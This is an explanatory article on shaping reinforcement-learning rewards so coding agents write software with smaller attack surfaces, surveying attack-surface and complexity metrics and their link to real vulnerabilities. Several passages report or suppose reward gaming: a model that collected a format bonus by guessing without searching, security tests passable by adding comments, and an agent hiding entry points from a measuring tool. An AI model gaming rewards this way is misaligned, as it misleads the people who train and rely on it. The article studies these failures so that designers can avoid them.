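# Training coding agents to prefer smaller attack surfaces through reward design

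## What does it mean to reward a coding agent for a smaller attack surface?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read a software project, edit the files and run the tests. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. On coding tasks, the reward usually depends only on whether the finished code passes the task's tests. Extra code then doesn't lower the reward, even when it gives an attacker another way into the program.

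The reward could account for this by falling as the program's attack surface grows. A program's attack surface is the parts of it that an attacker can use to send data in or get data out, such as the web addresses it answers, the network ports it opens and the files it reads. Training would then favor attempts that leave out the unneeded parts. Researchers have trained models to make smaller edits and to satisfy security scanners. Rewarding a smaller attack surface goes beyond that work, so much of the case for it rests on inference.

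The attack surface here is that of the software the agent writes. The agent also has its own attack surface, which consists of the commands it can run, the files and web pages it reads, and the permissions its user grants. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), written by employees of a company that develops security technology for coding agents, is about the agent's own attack surface. It cites an advisory about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a permissive default allowlist (the actions the agent may take without asking) made it possible to read files without authorization and send data out over the network. Tightening the allowlist protects the developer's machine but doesn't remove any addresses from the web service the agent has built.

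### From a task to a reward

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training one such agent, defines a task as a description, a repository (the project's files) set up so that its code runs, and a set of validation tests. The agent explores the repository, edits it and submits its changes as a patch. The line-by-line record of those changes is called the diff. A patch counts as correct if and only if it passes every test. Some tests fail before the change and should pass after it. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches patches that break something else.

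*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent whose only tool runs shell commands. The agent uses it to read and edit files, build the program and run tests, and one attempt takes tens to hundreds of commands. When the agent stops, the training system loads the task's tests into the agent's workspace, runs them, and returns a reward of 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. It does not evaluate the code in any other way.

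*CodeMidas* (2026) lists other rewards that researchers have tried, including those used in CodeRL (2022), which combined test results with a learned critic, and SWE-RL (2025), which rewarded similarity to a reference patch. A similarity reward would penalize a stray debugging page, since the reference patch presumably has none, but it would also penalize a sound solution that differs from the reference. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever tests exist and using other signals only as additions.

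The ones and zeros still have to become changes in the model. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt with the others. The comparison yields an "advantage", which sets how strongly training reinforces an attempt:

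A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If six of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.54 and each failing one gets −1.62. The training run in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used larger groups, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per batch and up to 200 turns in each attempt.

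If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Chang and colleagues discard such groups and sample replacements. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also removes information about how much better one attempt was than another. In a group of 16, they calculate, a lone best attempt gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1. So if every attempt in a group passes, a small penalty for extra attack surface would be the only difference in reward, and the division would give it the same effect as a large one. For their search agent, whose reward was noisy, they left the division out and got better results on held-out questions.

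### Two patches for one invoice

Take a web service that bills customers. The task is to let signed-in users download an invoice.

Patch A adds one route, meaning a web address and the function that handles requests to it. The function checks that the visitor is signed in and that the invoice belongs to them, then returns the file. Patch B adds the same code, plus a debug route that the agent built while tracking down an error and never removed. The debug route accepts an invoice number from anyone, signed in or not, and reports whether the file is ready.

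The tests sign in as a customer, request an invoice and check the file that comes back. Then they repeat the request without signing in and check that the service refuses. Both patches pass, so each earns a reward of 1.0. No test calls the debug route, because whoever wrote the tests could not have known it would exist.

If the six passing attempts in the group of eight are three copies of patch A and three of patch B, all six get +0.54, so training reinforces the debug route exactly as much as the clean patch. If all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing from the group. Tests-only training therefore preserves whatever habit the model already had of leaving debug routes in its patches. It would strengthen that habit, though, if attempts with a debug route passed more often because the route helped the agent find its mistake.

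Agents sometimes write code like patch B. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) checked programs written by three Claude models against SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect data. An upload service by Claude Fable 5 had a download route with no sign-in or ownership check. It also left an interactive debugger reachable, which could let an outsider run code on the server. An upload service by Claude Opus 4.8 had an open download route and a page that returned every user's name and email address. These are outright vulnerabilities, worse than patch B. They were rare, all came from neutral prompts, and none appeared in the corresponding round with directed prompts.

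### Fewer vulnerabilities, less surface, smaller diffs

A developer who prefers patch A might want fewer vulnerabilities (errors that an attacker can exploit), a smaller attack surface, or a smaller diff. These goals differ a good deal, but comparing the two patches shows little about how, because patch A does at least as well as patch B on all three.

A program's attack surface is distinct from its vulnerabilities. In Nextgov's *Improving software security by shrinking its attack surface* (2007), Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist who helped develop ways of measuring attack surfaces, says of a program's entry and exit points, "They're all legitimate." The invoice route is attack surface, and the customer asked for it. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, including Wing, 2007) takes a larger surface to mean that an attacker can probably exploit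 whatever vulnerabilities there are with less effort and more damage. It says that a large measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities, nor do few vulnerabilities imply a small measurement.

Shrinking the attack surface is useful even when the code behind it may be fine. Michael Howard, then a security manager at Microsoft, argues in *Attack Surface*, an article for developers, that all code has some chance of containing a vulnerability. Code that is perfect by today's standards can still fail against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. One of his examples is a bug in PCT, an old protocol for secure connections. The faulty code was in both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, but the newer system had a smaller attack surface because it shipped with PCT turned off, so the bug didn't affect it by default. By the same reasoning, patch B's debug route is a liability even if it leaks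 nothing of value today. Given one path that requires a sign-in and one that doesn't, Howard expects the attacker to take the anonymous one.

Vulnerabilities can also change while the attack surface stays the same. If patch A did not check that the invoice belongs to the customer, the service would have the same routes and the same sign-in requirement, but any customer could read everyone else's invoices by changing the number in the address. Counting routes would not reveal this flaw, because it requires no extra route. The flaw is called broken access control, and *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a method for finding it, locates the defect in the relation between a user and a resource, meaning who may act on what. In November 2025, a flaw of this kind in the API used for reviewing papers at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, revealed who had written and who was reviewing each of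 over 10,000 submitted papers.

Deleting the ownership check also makes the diff shorter, so diff size can be a misleading measure of security. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) builds its experiments on pairs of programs that differ by a security fix. In one example, the fix adds a bounds check, which ensures that a value is within the permitted range. Without the check, the program is shorter and passes the same functional tests, but it is vulnerable. A reward based only on test results and diff length would rank the vulnerable version above the safe one.

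A longer patch isn't necessarily safer either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that should have stopped attackers from getting their own input run as a shell command. The patch added a length check and renamed the surrounding variables but kept the original shell call, so the vulnerability remained. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and the example is little evidence of how often today's agents do this. A diff can also grow without giving attackers a new way in. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 added 60 lines inside a single function for a bug that one changed line would fix, and passed the same five tests.

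A tiny change in the diff can greatly change the attack surface. In Flask, a Python framework for web services, one setting, `debug=True`, turns on the interactive debugger that appeared in Claude Fable 5's upload service. Two versions of patch A could also have the same number of lines, with one answering requests from the whole internet and the other only from the company's network.

### What the idea depends on

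Coding agents have much room to improve at writing secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions asked only for functionality, and hidden tests then attacked the finished program. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack on only 25.1%. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put agents in situations where human programmers had introduced memory errors into C and C++ projects, and the best agent's code was correct and secure in 23.8% of cases. Both benchmarks use tasks where a vulnerability is known to have occurred, so their figures overstate the risk in everyday work, but they leave little doubt that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security.

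Whether a smaller attack surface would have helped depends on how well the metrics predict vulnerabilities. In a third of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent could only fill in marked gaps in existing files, against a fixed interface, so it had little opportunity to add a route. The failures in those tasks presumably come from checks that the agent left out, and a penalty for extra entry points would almost never have applied. The case for the penalty is stronger when the agent decides what the program exposes, such as when it builds a service from scratch.

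Any such metric also has to remain reliable when an agent is trained to optimize it. The agent may learn to game the metric, raising its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Chang and colleagues gave their search agent a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format, but removed it after the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. Security tests can be gamed too. The experts who worked with Wu and colleagues found that many of the existing tests they started from inspected the text of the code rather than its behavior, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding particular comments. They rewrote the tests. Similarly, an agent that learned to hide an entry point from the counting tool would lower its measured attack surface without reducing the real one.

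Rewarding a smaller attack surface can also reduce task success. An empty patch scores best on any measure of attack surface. It also passes every security test, which is why Wu and colleagues give credit only for code that also works. Keeping functional tests in the reward rules out the empty patch, but the agent may still learn to avoid a second edit that the task requires, or to drop the ownership check because it takes up lines. At least one developer already selects for small patches. The KwaiKAT Team includes "patch minimality" among the qualities it scores when choosing attempts to train on. That is a preference about the diff, though, and a correct patch can be small and still increase the attack surface. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, advises reviewers in a draft guide to ask whether a change will increase the application's attack surface. Patch A does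 increase it, even though it is correct. A reward that penalized every increase would penalize patch A too, so the penalty has to be small enough that adding the invoice route still earns more reward than failing the task.

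## How are attack surface and complexity measured?

A penalty for extra attack surface needs a number that goes up when a patch adds something like the debug route. Michael Howard devised one at Microsoft, where product groups wanted to know how much more secure their next release was than the one on sale. He asked respected security academics and concluded that nobody knew how to answer that question. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) therefore measures something narrower than overall security by counting the features that an attacker can try, whether or not they contain flaws.

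### Howard's count for Windows

Howard looked through old Windows vulnerabilities, worked out what the attackers had used to get in, and listed 17 "attack vectors". They include open sockets (the points where a program accepts network connections), services (programs that run in the background), guest accounts, and files over which every user has full control. Each vector has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. The sum of the weights of every instance on a machine is the machine's Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

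Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half of Windows 2000's 348.9. Installing Microsoft's web server nearly doubled the score of the older Windows NT 4, from 316.9 to 597.9, but raised Server 2003's score only to 188.8.

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three vectors and listed all the weights. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, a channel that attackers generally can't reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A default service with administrator rights and one open socket therefore adds 3.1.

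These weights are expert judgements, and no measurement shows that a named pipe is four-fifths as dangerous as a socket. They also miss some distinctions. For example, a socket adds 1.0 whether the service behind it runs as an administrator or as an ordinary user. The total can mislead because ten extra sockets and ten extra web handlers both add 10.0, though they open a machine to different attacks. Howard and colleagues therefore advise comparing versions one vector at a time. They call it a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux using this method, because the relevant features and threats differ. Howard also noted that a developer could skew the figures by putting several features behind a single counted point.

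The quotient describes a running configuration, not source code. Microsoft's security checklist for Windows NT 4 with a web server includes disabling services, removing unneeded accounts and tightening file permissions. Following it cut the quotient from 598.3 to 395.4 without any change to the operating system's code, so a tool that analyzes only source code would miss the difference.

### Manadhata and Wing's model

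*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines attack surface for any program, starting from how data crosses the program's boundary. This definition replaced a list of Windows features, which is of little use for a billing service written in Python.

A direct entry point is a function that takes in data from outside the program. The data may arrive when a user or another program calls the function, when the function reads a file or database, or when it calls another program and gets a result. An indirect entry point receives such data from another function in the same program. A direct exit point is a function that sends data out of the program, and an indirect exit point passes data to a function that sends it out.

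In the invoice service, the function that handles the download address is a direct entry point because it receives an invoice number from the visitor. If it passes that number to a second function that strips out spaces, the second function is an indirect entry point. The first function is also a direct exit point because it sends the file back to the visitor.

The model's other two kinds of resource are channels and untrusted data items. Channels are the means of connecting to the program, such as the network port on which the service listens. Untrusted data items are stored data that both the program and an attacker can access, such as files, cookies and database records. An attacker who can change a file that the program later reads can send it data without connecting to it. The attack surface consists of the entry and exit points (M), the channels (C) and the untrusted data items (I).

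This definition allows some comparisons without weights. Manadhata and Wing prove that adding resources to a system's attack surface, with all else equal, enlarges the set of potential attacks, because the attacker keeps every existing option and gains new ones. Patch B has everything in patch A plus a debug route, so it allows more potential attacks regardless of a route's weight. The theorem can't rank two patches when one adds a route and the other opens a port.

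For such cases the model gives each resource a weight, its damage-effort ratio, which is the harm it allows divided by the access an attacker needs to use it. The measurement is then three totals:

(Σ ratio of each entry or exit point, Σ ratio of each channel, Σ ratio of each data item)

The harm from a function depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. The harm from a channel depends on its protocol, since some protocols restrict what a sender can transmit. The harm from a data item depends on its type, because a file can hold executable code but an entry in the Windows registry, which stores settings, can't. For all three, the divisor reflects who has access, so a resource open to anyone weighs more than the same resource that requires a sign-in.

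### Two mail servers

Manadhata and Wing applied the model to Courier and Cyrus, two open-source servers that mail programs fetch messages from. Each has a little over 30,000 lines of relevant C code. They assigned privilege values of 5 to root (full control of the machine), 4 to a special account that can read every user's mail, and 3 to an ordinary signed-in user. They assigned access values of 4 to administrators, 3 to signed-in users and 1 to anonymous or unidentified visitors. The counts that Manadhata and colleagues list give the first total as follows.

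| Server | Privilege | Who has access | Direct entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | unidentified visitors | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root | signed-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | signed-in user | signed-in users | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| **Courier** | | | **217** | | **417.67** |
| Cyrus | special account | unidentified visitors | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
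| Cyrus | special account | anonymous users | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | signed-in users | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | administrators | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |
| **Cyrus** | | | **134** | | **343.00** |

A function that runs under several combinations of privilege and access counts once for each, so these are not 217 and 134 different functions.

A program's score can fall a long way without anyone deleting a function. In Courier, 45 points, about a fifth of them, produce more than half of the total score because they run as root and anyone can reach them. Requiring a password before that code runs would cut their contribution from 225 to 75 and lower Courier's total to 267.67, below that of Cyrus.

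The totals for channels and data items are smaller. Courier has two network channels open to anyone, which count 1 each, and a local channel that requires a signed-in user, which counts 1/4, for a total of 2.25. Cyrus has one more network channel, which users use to edit their mail filters, so its total is 3.25. The data items are all files. They total 72.13 for Courier and 66.50 for Cyrus, mostly from files that every user of the machine can access.

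The full results are (417.67, 2.25, 72.13) for Courier and (343.00, 3.25, 66.50) for Cyrus, so neither server is smaller on every dimension. The model doesn't specify how to weigh a channel against a function. Manadhata and colleagues would choose Cyrus if the concern is an attacker gaining higher privileges, and Courier if it is the number of open channels. Training has no administrator to make that choice case by case, so whoever combines the three totals into one reward has to set their relative weights in advance.

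### How much depends on the weights

Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers assigned to privileges and access are subjective. They tested how much this matters by widening the gaps between successive levels. Courier's function total stayed larger than Cyrus's under almost every choice of numbers, because Courier has many more entry and exit points.

Two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, were much closer in size, with 107 and 109 points. Which one had the smaller total depended on the gaps chosen between privilege levels and between access levels. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD had the smaller total, 349.7 against 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, Wu-FTPD did, 1672.1 against 1785.3. The resulting advice was to use medium gaps for privileges and medium or large gaps for access, so that neither dominates the total.

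Two patches for the same task will usually resemble the file-transfer servers more than the mail servers. Each adds a few functions to the same large program, and unless one patch contains the other, which scores better may well depend on the weights.

The model also treats every method as exploitable. A ten-line function that three people have reviewed counts as much as an untested file parser with the same privilege and access. This assumption is cautious, since a function that looks sound may have a flaw, but it means the measurement doesn't reflect code quality, so a large attack surface doesn't necessarily mean many vulnerabilities. The model doesn't cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from details such as how long a computation takes.

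### What the formal definitions leave out

Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, started from reported vulnerabilities instead of a definition. They read 810 vulnerability reports and 634 entries in a public catalogue of common weaknesses. For each one, they noted where an attacker could get in, what the target was, and which mechanism made the attack possible, then grouped the notes until categories emerged. They identified 254 attack surface components that they could not find in earlier work. Earlier work had covered 8 of the 119 components at the source code level, or 6.7%.

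The additions include configuration files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), plug-ins and third-party libraries. They also include reflection, where a program looks up its own functions by name as it runs, and deserialization, where it turns received data back into working objects.

The 6.7% overstates the gap. Many of the new components are specific cases of what Manadhata and Wing define in general terms. For instance, a function that handles web requests is an entry point. Others, such as weak encryption and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events), are faults in the code rather than ways of getting data in or out. The omissions matter more for the counting tool than for the definition, because the tool won't count components, such as plug-ins, that aren't on its list.

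Researchers don't agree on how to define "attack surface". *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, found that professionals mean different things by the phrase. Two training teams could therefore both report a smaller attack surface while counting different things.

### Complexity, size and dependencies

Complexity metrics are much easier to compute, because they need only the source code. Here is a version of the function that patch A adds, with its sign-in check and its ownership check:

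```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice):
    if user is None:
        return "Sign in first", 401
    if invoice.owner != user.id:
        return "Not your invoice", 403
    return send_file(invoice.path)
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. *Index of code metrics*, in the documentation for the static analyser PMD, gives the formula e − n + 2p, where n is the number of nodes in a graph of the code's possible steps, e is the number of links between them, and p is the number of separate graphs. The download function has six nodes (two conditions, three return statements and an end) and seven links in one graph, so its cyclomatic complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

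Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics*, which documents the widely used code-checking platform SonarQube, gives a shortcut to the same answer, which is to add one to the number of conditional branches. What counts as a branch varies by language. SonarQube adds one for each `throw` statement (which reports an error) in JavaScript but not in Java. If the download function used `throw` for its two refusals, it would score 5 in JavaScript and 3 in Java.

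Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to follow. Campbell's rules for Sonar, set out in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, add one point for each condition or loop, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. They add nothing for the function itself or for shorthand that makes code easier to read. The download function scores 2. Moving its second condition inside the first would raise the score to 3 without changing its cyclomatic complexity. Two of Campbell's examples have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the one that adds up prime numbers with a loop inside a loop has a cognitive complexity of 7, while the one that picks a word from a short list of cases has a cognitive complexity of 1.

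Some evidence supports cognitive complexity as a measure of how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) pools about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People tended to take longer to read code with higher scores and to rate it as more difficult, but results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. These findings don't show whether code with higher scores is easier to attack.

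Neither metric accounts for who can reach the code. Removing the ownership check from the download function would make it less safe, but would lower its cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 2 and its cognitive complexity from 2 to 1. A debug function that looks up an invoice and returns its status, with no conditions, scores 1 and 0, the lowest possible values. In this example, all the complexity above the minimum comes from the checks that protect customers.

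Lines of code have the same problem. SonarQube counts every line that contains something other than spaces and comments. By that count, the download function has six lines, or four without the ownership check. Campbell notes that cyclomatic complexity tracks lines of code across whole applications, so using both measures may add little.

Churn is the amount of code added, changed or deleted over a period. For a single patch, it is the size of the diff, which researchers can also measure as an edit distance in tokens (the pieces a language model splits text into).

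A dependency count is the number of outside packages a program needs. It may include only the packages the project names, or also the packages those need in turn. The two counts can differ greatly because one new line in a project's dependency file can bring in dozens of packages. SonarQube reports known security and licensing risks in dependencies. This differs from a dependency count because adding a package with no known risks raises the count but not the number of risks.

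### Scoring a single patch

Howard and colleagues imagined a "dial" on the developer's screen that would show whether the latest edit had increased or decreased the attack surface. A reward needs the same information for every patch. In principle, this means measuring the attack surface before and after the patch with the same tool, weights and configuration, then taking the difference.

Suppose the invoice service has a privilege value of 3, and access has a value of 3 for signed-in users and 1 for everyone else. Each route's handler counts once as an entry point and once as an exit point. Patch A then adds 2 × 3/3 = 2 to the function total. Patch B adds the same 2 plus 2 × 3/1 = 6 for the debug route, which makes 8. Neither patch opens a new port, so the channel total doesn't change.

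That result depends on how the tool decides who has access. Manadhata and colleagues count any function that runs before the sign-in check as open to everyone. Under a literal reading of that rule, the download function above adds 6, the same as the debug route, because it starts before it knows who the visitor is. If the web framework checked the sign-in before calling the function, the function would add 2, even though both designs keep out the same visitors.

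The ownership check can also distort the score. If the programmer moves it into a separate function that reads the owner's name from the database, that function counts as a direct entry point because it takes in stored data, and it adds 3/3 = 1 to the score. The safe patch then scores worse than one with no check. OWASP also treats code that checks authentication as part of the attack surface, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

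The tool has to examine the whole program because a patch can change the role of code that it doesn't touch. If a new route passes a visitor's input to an old internal function, that function becomes an indirect entry point even though none of its lines appear in the diff. SonarQube reports separate figures for new code, and measuring only the lines in the diff would take less computation, but it would miss this kind of change.

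In the mail server study, Manadhata and colleagues first marked the places in the source code where each server changes its privileges and where it checks a user's identity. They then used a program called cflow to produce a call graph, which shows which functions call which. Any function that called an input or output function on a prepared list, such as `read`, counted as a direct entry or exit point, and its position relative to the marks determined its privilege and access. Finding these points was automatic, but placing the marks required knowledge of the program.

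The team could not identify indirect entry points automatically because it found no tool that could trace data from one function to the next. For the mail servers, it listed only those reachable from the program's main function. The function totals above include only direct points, so they understate the attack surface. Data-flow analysers such as CodeQL can now do much of that tracing, though they still need a list of the functions that bring data in.

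To identify channels and data items, the team observed default installations of the servers as they ran, because it is difficult to tell from source code which ports a program will open or which files it will read. Both mail servers opened all their channels at startup, so the list of channels was complete, but a larger system might open some later. Some tools automate this step. Microsoft's Attack Surface Analyzer, for example, finds potential input vectors on a system, according to *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015). A training system that runs an agent's code against tests could also check for open ports, but it would detect only ports that the code opened during the tests.

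The C method doesn't carry over easily to the languages used for most web services. In Flask, a handler need not call anything like `read`. The programmer attaches it to a web address, and the framework calls it when a request arrives, so the tool has to account for Flask's conventions. Python also lets a program create routes in a loop, load a module named in a settings file, or pick a function by a name computed at runtime. The source code therefore can't always show which function will run, and the tool must either miss the connection or assume that many functions might be reachable. It helps to start the application, because Flask can then list every registered route, but the list doesn't show whether a handler checks who owns an invoice.

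Configuration makes attack surface hard to measure even in simple programs. An environment variable can turn on Flask's debugger without any change to the code, and a deployment file can determine whether a port accepts connections from one machine or from the whole internet. A tool can read that file if it is in the repository and the tool supports its format, but often the file is kept elsewhere. For example, many companies put a separate server in front of the application to control which addresses outsiders can reach, and its settings may be stored where neither the agent nor the measuring tool can read them.

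## How well do these metrics predict real vulnerabilities?

Even an accurate measurement is worth rewarding only if code with a worse score is more likely to be vulnerable. Researchers usually test this by finding the files that developers changed to fix past vulnerabilities and checking whether those files had scored differently from the rest. Most of this work concerns complexity and churn. Researchers have tested attack surface much less, probably because it is hard to measure.

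### Firefox and the Linux kernel

*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested 28 metrics on the Firefox browser and the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Some metrics described the code itself, such as its length and complexity. Others described its history, including how often a file had changed, how many lines had changed, how many developers had worked on it and what else they had worked on. A file counted as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, and as neutral if nobody had found one.

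For Firefox, the team combined 34 releases into 11 groups, trained a statistical model on three groups at a time and used it to predict the vulnerable files in the next group. This resembles real use, where only past data is available. The kernel had 13,568 files and 258 known vulnerabilities but just one release, so the team trained on nine-tenths of the files and tested on the rest. The team aimed for a recall of at least 70% (the share of vulnerable files the model flags) with a false positive rate below 25% (the share of neutral files it flags).

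The Firefox results below compare the inspection work needed to find the same share of vulnerable files, or of vulnerabilities, when choosing files using the metrics versus at random.

| Metrics in the model | Recall | False positive rate | Fewer files to inspect | Fewer lines to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, developer activity, or all kinds combined | 68–88% | 17–26% | 66–80% | 16–42% |
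| Complexity only | 76–86% | 22–34% | 61–72% | 7% at best, 3% more at worst |

Complexity metrics found about as many vulnerable files as the other metrics, but they did so by flagging big files, so an inspector would have read almost as much code as with random selection. On the kernel, the complexity models missed the target in every run and reduced the lines to inspect by 7%, while the other models reduced them by over 28%. Shin and colleagues concluded that a project's history indicates vulnerabilities better than the complexity of its code.

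Churn was among the better predictors. The most reliable churn metric was the number of times a file had changed, which met the target in all 80 Firefox tests, while the number of lines changed met it in somewhat more than half. A five-line patch and a fifty-line patch each add one change to a file's history, so the stronger result doesn't support a penalty on large diffs.

Results from other projects are mixed. According to Shin and colleagues, Walden and colleagues compared three complexity metrics with vulnerabilities in 14 PHP web applications and found that the correlations differed greatly between applications. Morrison and colleagues found no significant relation between complexity and vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. If the relation varies this much between projects, a penalty tuned on one repository may be wrong for others among the thousands that coding agents train on.

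### Why most alarms are false

A recall of 80% with a false positive rate of 25% sounds respectable. Its practical value depends on how many files are vulnerable to begin with, and in both of these projects it was fewer than 1.4%. Suppose a project has 11,000 files, about the size of one of the Firefox releases, and exactly 1.4% of them are vulnerable. A model that performs at those rates gives these results:

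| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 123 | 31 | 154 |
| No known vulnerability | 2,712 | 8,134 | 10,846 |
| **Total** | **2,835** | **8,165** | **11,000** |

Only 123 of the 2,835 flagged files are vulnerable, a precision of 4.3%. For half of the flagged files to be vulnerable at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 25% to about 1.1%.

The real models did no better, with precision below 5% on both projects. In one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 files. Shin and colleagues calculated that one engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them all at one file a day.

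Vulnerable files can be rarer still. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) traced 703 vulnerabilities through five releases of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The share of files that developers fixed for a vulnerability in the year after each release ranged from 3.35% in 2011 to 0.28% in 2014. At 0.28%, the same model would have a precision of about 0.9%.

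In the example, a flagged file is about 11 times as likely to be vulnerable as an unflagged one, which helps a security team decide where to start reading. A reward instead lowers the score of whatever the model flags. Training can tolerate random errors because it averages over many attempts, but the model's errors are not random. It flags files because they are long or busy, so an agent penalized for those flags would learn to avoid long and busy files, whether or not they are vulnerable.

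A reward could instead penalize only files that exceed some limit. In *Data-driven Insights from Vulnerability Discovery Metrics*, Munaiah and Meneely derived such limits from six large projects and applied them to the Chromium files known to have been vulnerable. The lowest limit on complexity (a total of 197 across a file's functions) caught 17% of those files, and the lowest limit on length (1,099 lines) caught 11%. Most of the vulnerable files were of ordinary length, although a longer file may be more likely to contain a vulnerability. Only one metric caught more than a quarter of the vulnerable files. It caught 70% by measuring whether a file's developers also worked on many other files. An agent can't change that by writing a patch differently, because it depends on how the project divides its work.

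### Size behind the other metrics

Long files tend to have more branches, changes, developers and calls to other files. They also have more places for a mistake, so almost any count will correlate with vulnerabilities, even if the thing counted is harmless.

Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with Chrome in *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities*. They studied coupling, the degree to which files depend on each other. A change to one file can break an assumption in another, and developers may overlook a connection that passes through several files. The study covered 16,268 files, 290 of which developers had changed to fix vulnerabilities. Almost 70% of the vulnerable files belonged to one group in which every file depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. That group contained 44% of all the files.

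Every metric correlated with vulnerability, but lines of code also correlated at 0.80 with both complexity and churn. The metrics overlapped so much that Lagerström and colleagues couldn't put them all into one statistical model. They kept churn and left out lines of code, complexity and the number of files each file depends on.

A partial correlation offers a rough way to separate them. It estimates how strongly a metric is related to vulnerability once the effect of size has been removed:

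r(m,v | s) = (r_mv − r_ms · r_vs) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_vs²))

Here m is the metric, v is whether the file was vulnerable and s is its size. In the Chrome data, complexity has a correlation of 0.110 with vulnerability and 0.804 with size, and size has a correlation of 0.135 with vulnerability. The numerator is therefore 0.110 − 0.804 × 0.135, which is almost zero. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for the other published correlations.

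| Metric | Correlation with vulnerability | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Files it depends on | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lines of code | 0.14 | n/a |
| Complexity of its most complex function | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Files that depend on it | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Membership of the large group | 0.07 | 0.04 |

All the correlations look small partly because vulnerable files are rare, which limits how high a correlation can go. How the correlations change after accounting for file length is more informative than their values. Complexity adds nothing beyond length, while churn keeps about two-thirds of its correlation and coupling keeps some. These are linear correlations from one browser, so they aren't conclusive, but they agree with the Firefox result that complexity mostly identifies large files.

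Research on ordinary faults supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports that El Emam and colleagues found that most of a standard set of metrics for classes (units of object-oriented code) were no longer associated with faults once the researchers controlled for class size. It also describes a survey of 72 studies that predicted faults in one project using data from others. In that survey, ranking modules by lines of code did as well as or better than most of the sophisticated models.

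Bugs and vulnerabilities are different, though. In Chromium, Camilo and colleagues found only a weak association between a file's earlier bugs and its later vulnerabilities. The files with the most bugs per line weren't the ones with the most vulnerabilities per line. File length was a better indicator of vulnerabilities than any category of ordinary bug, so size seems to matter for them as well.

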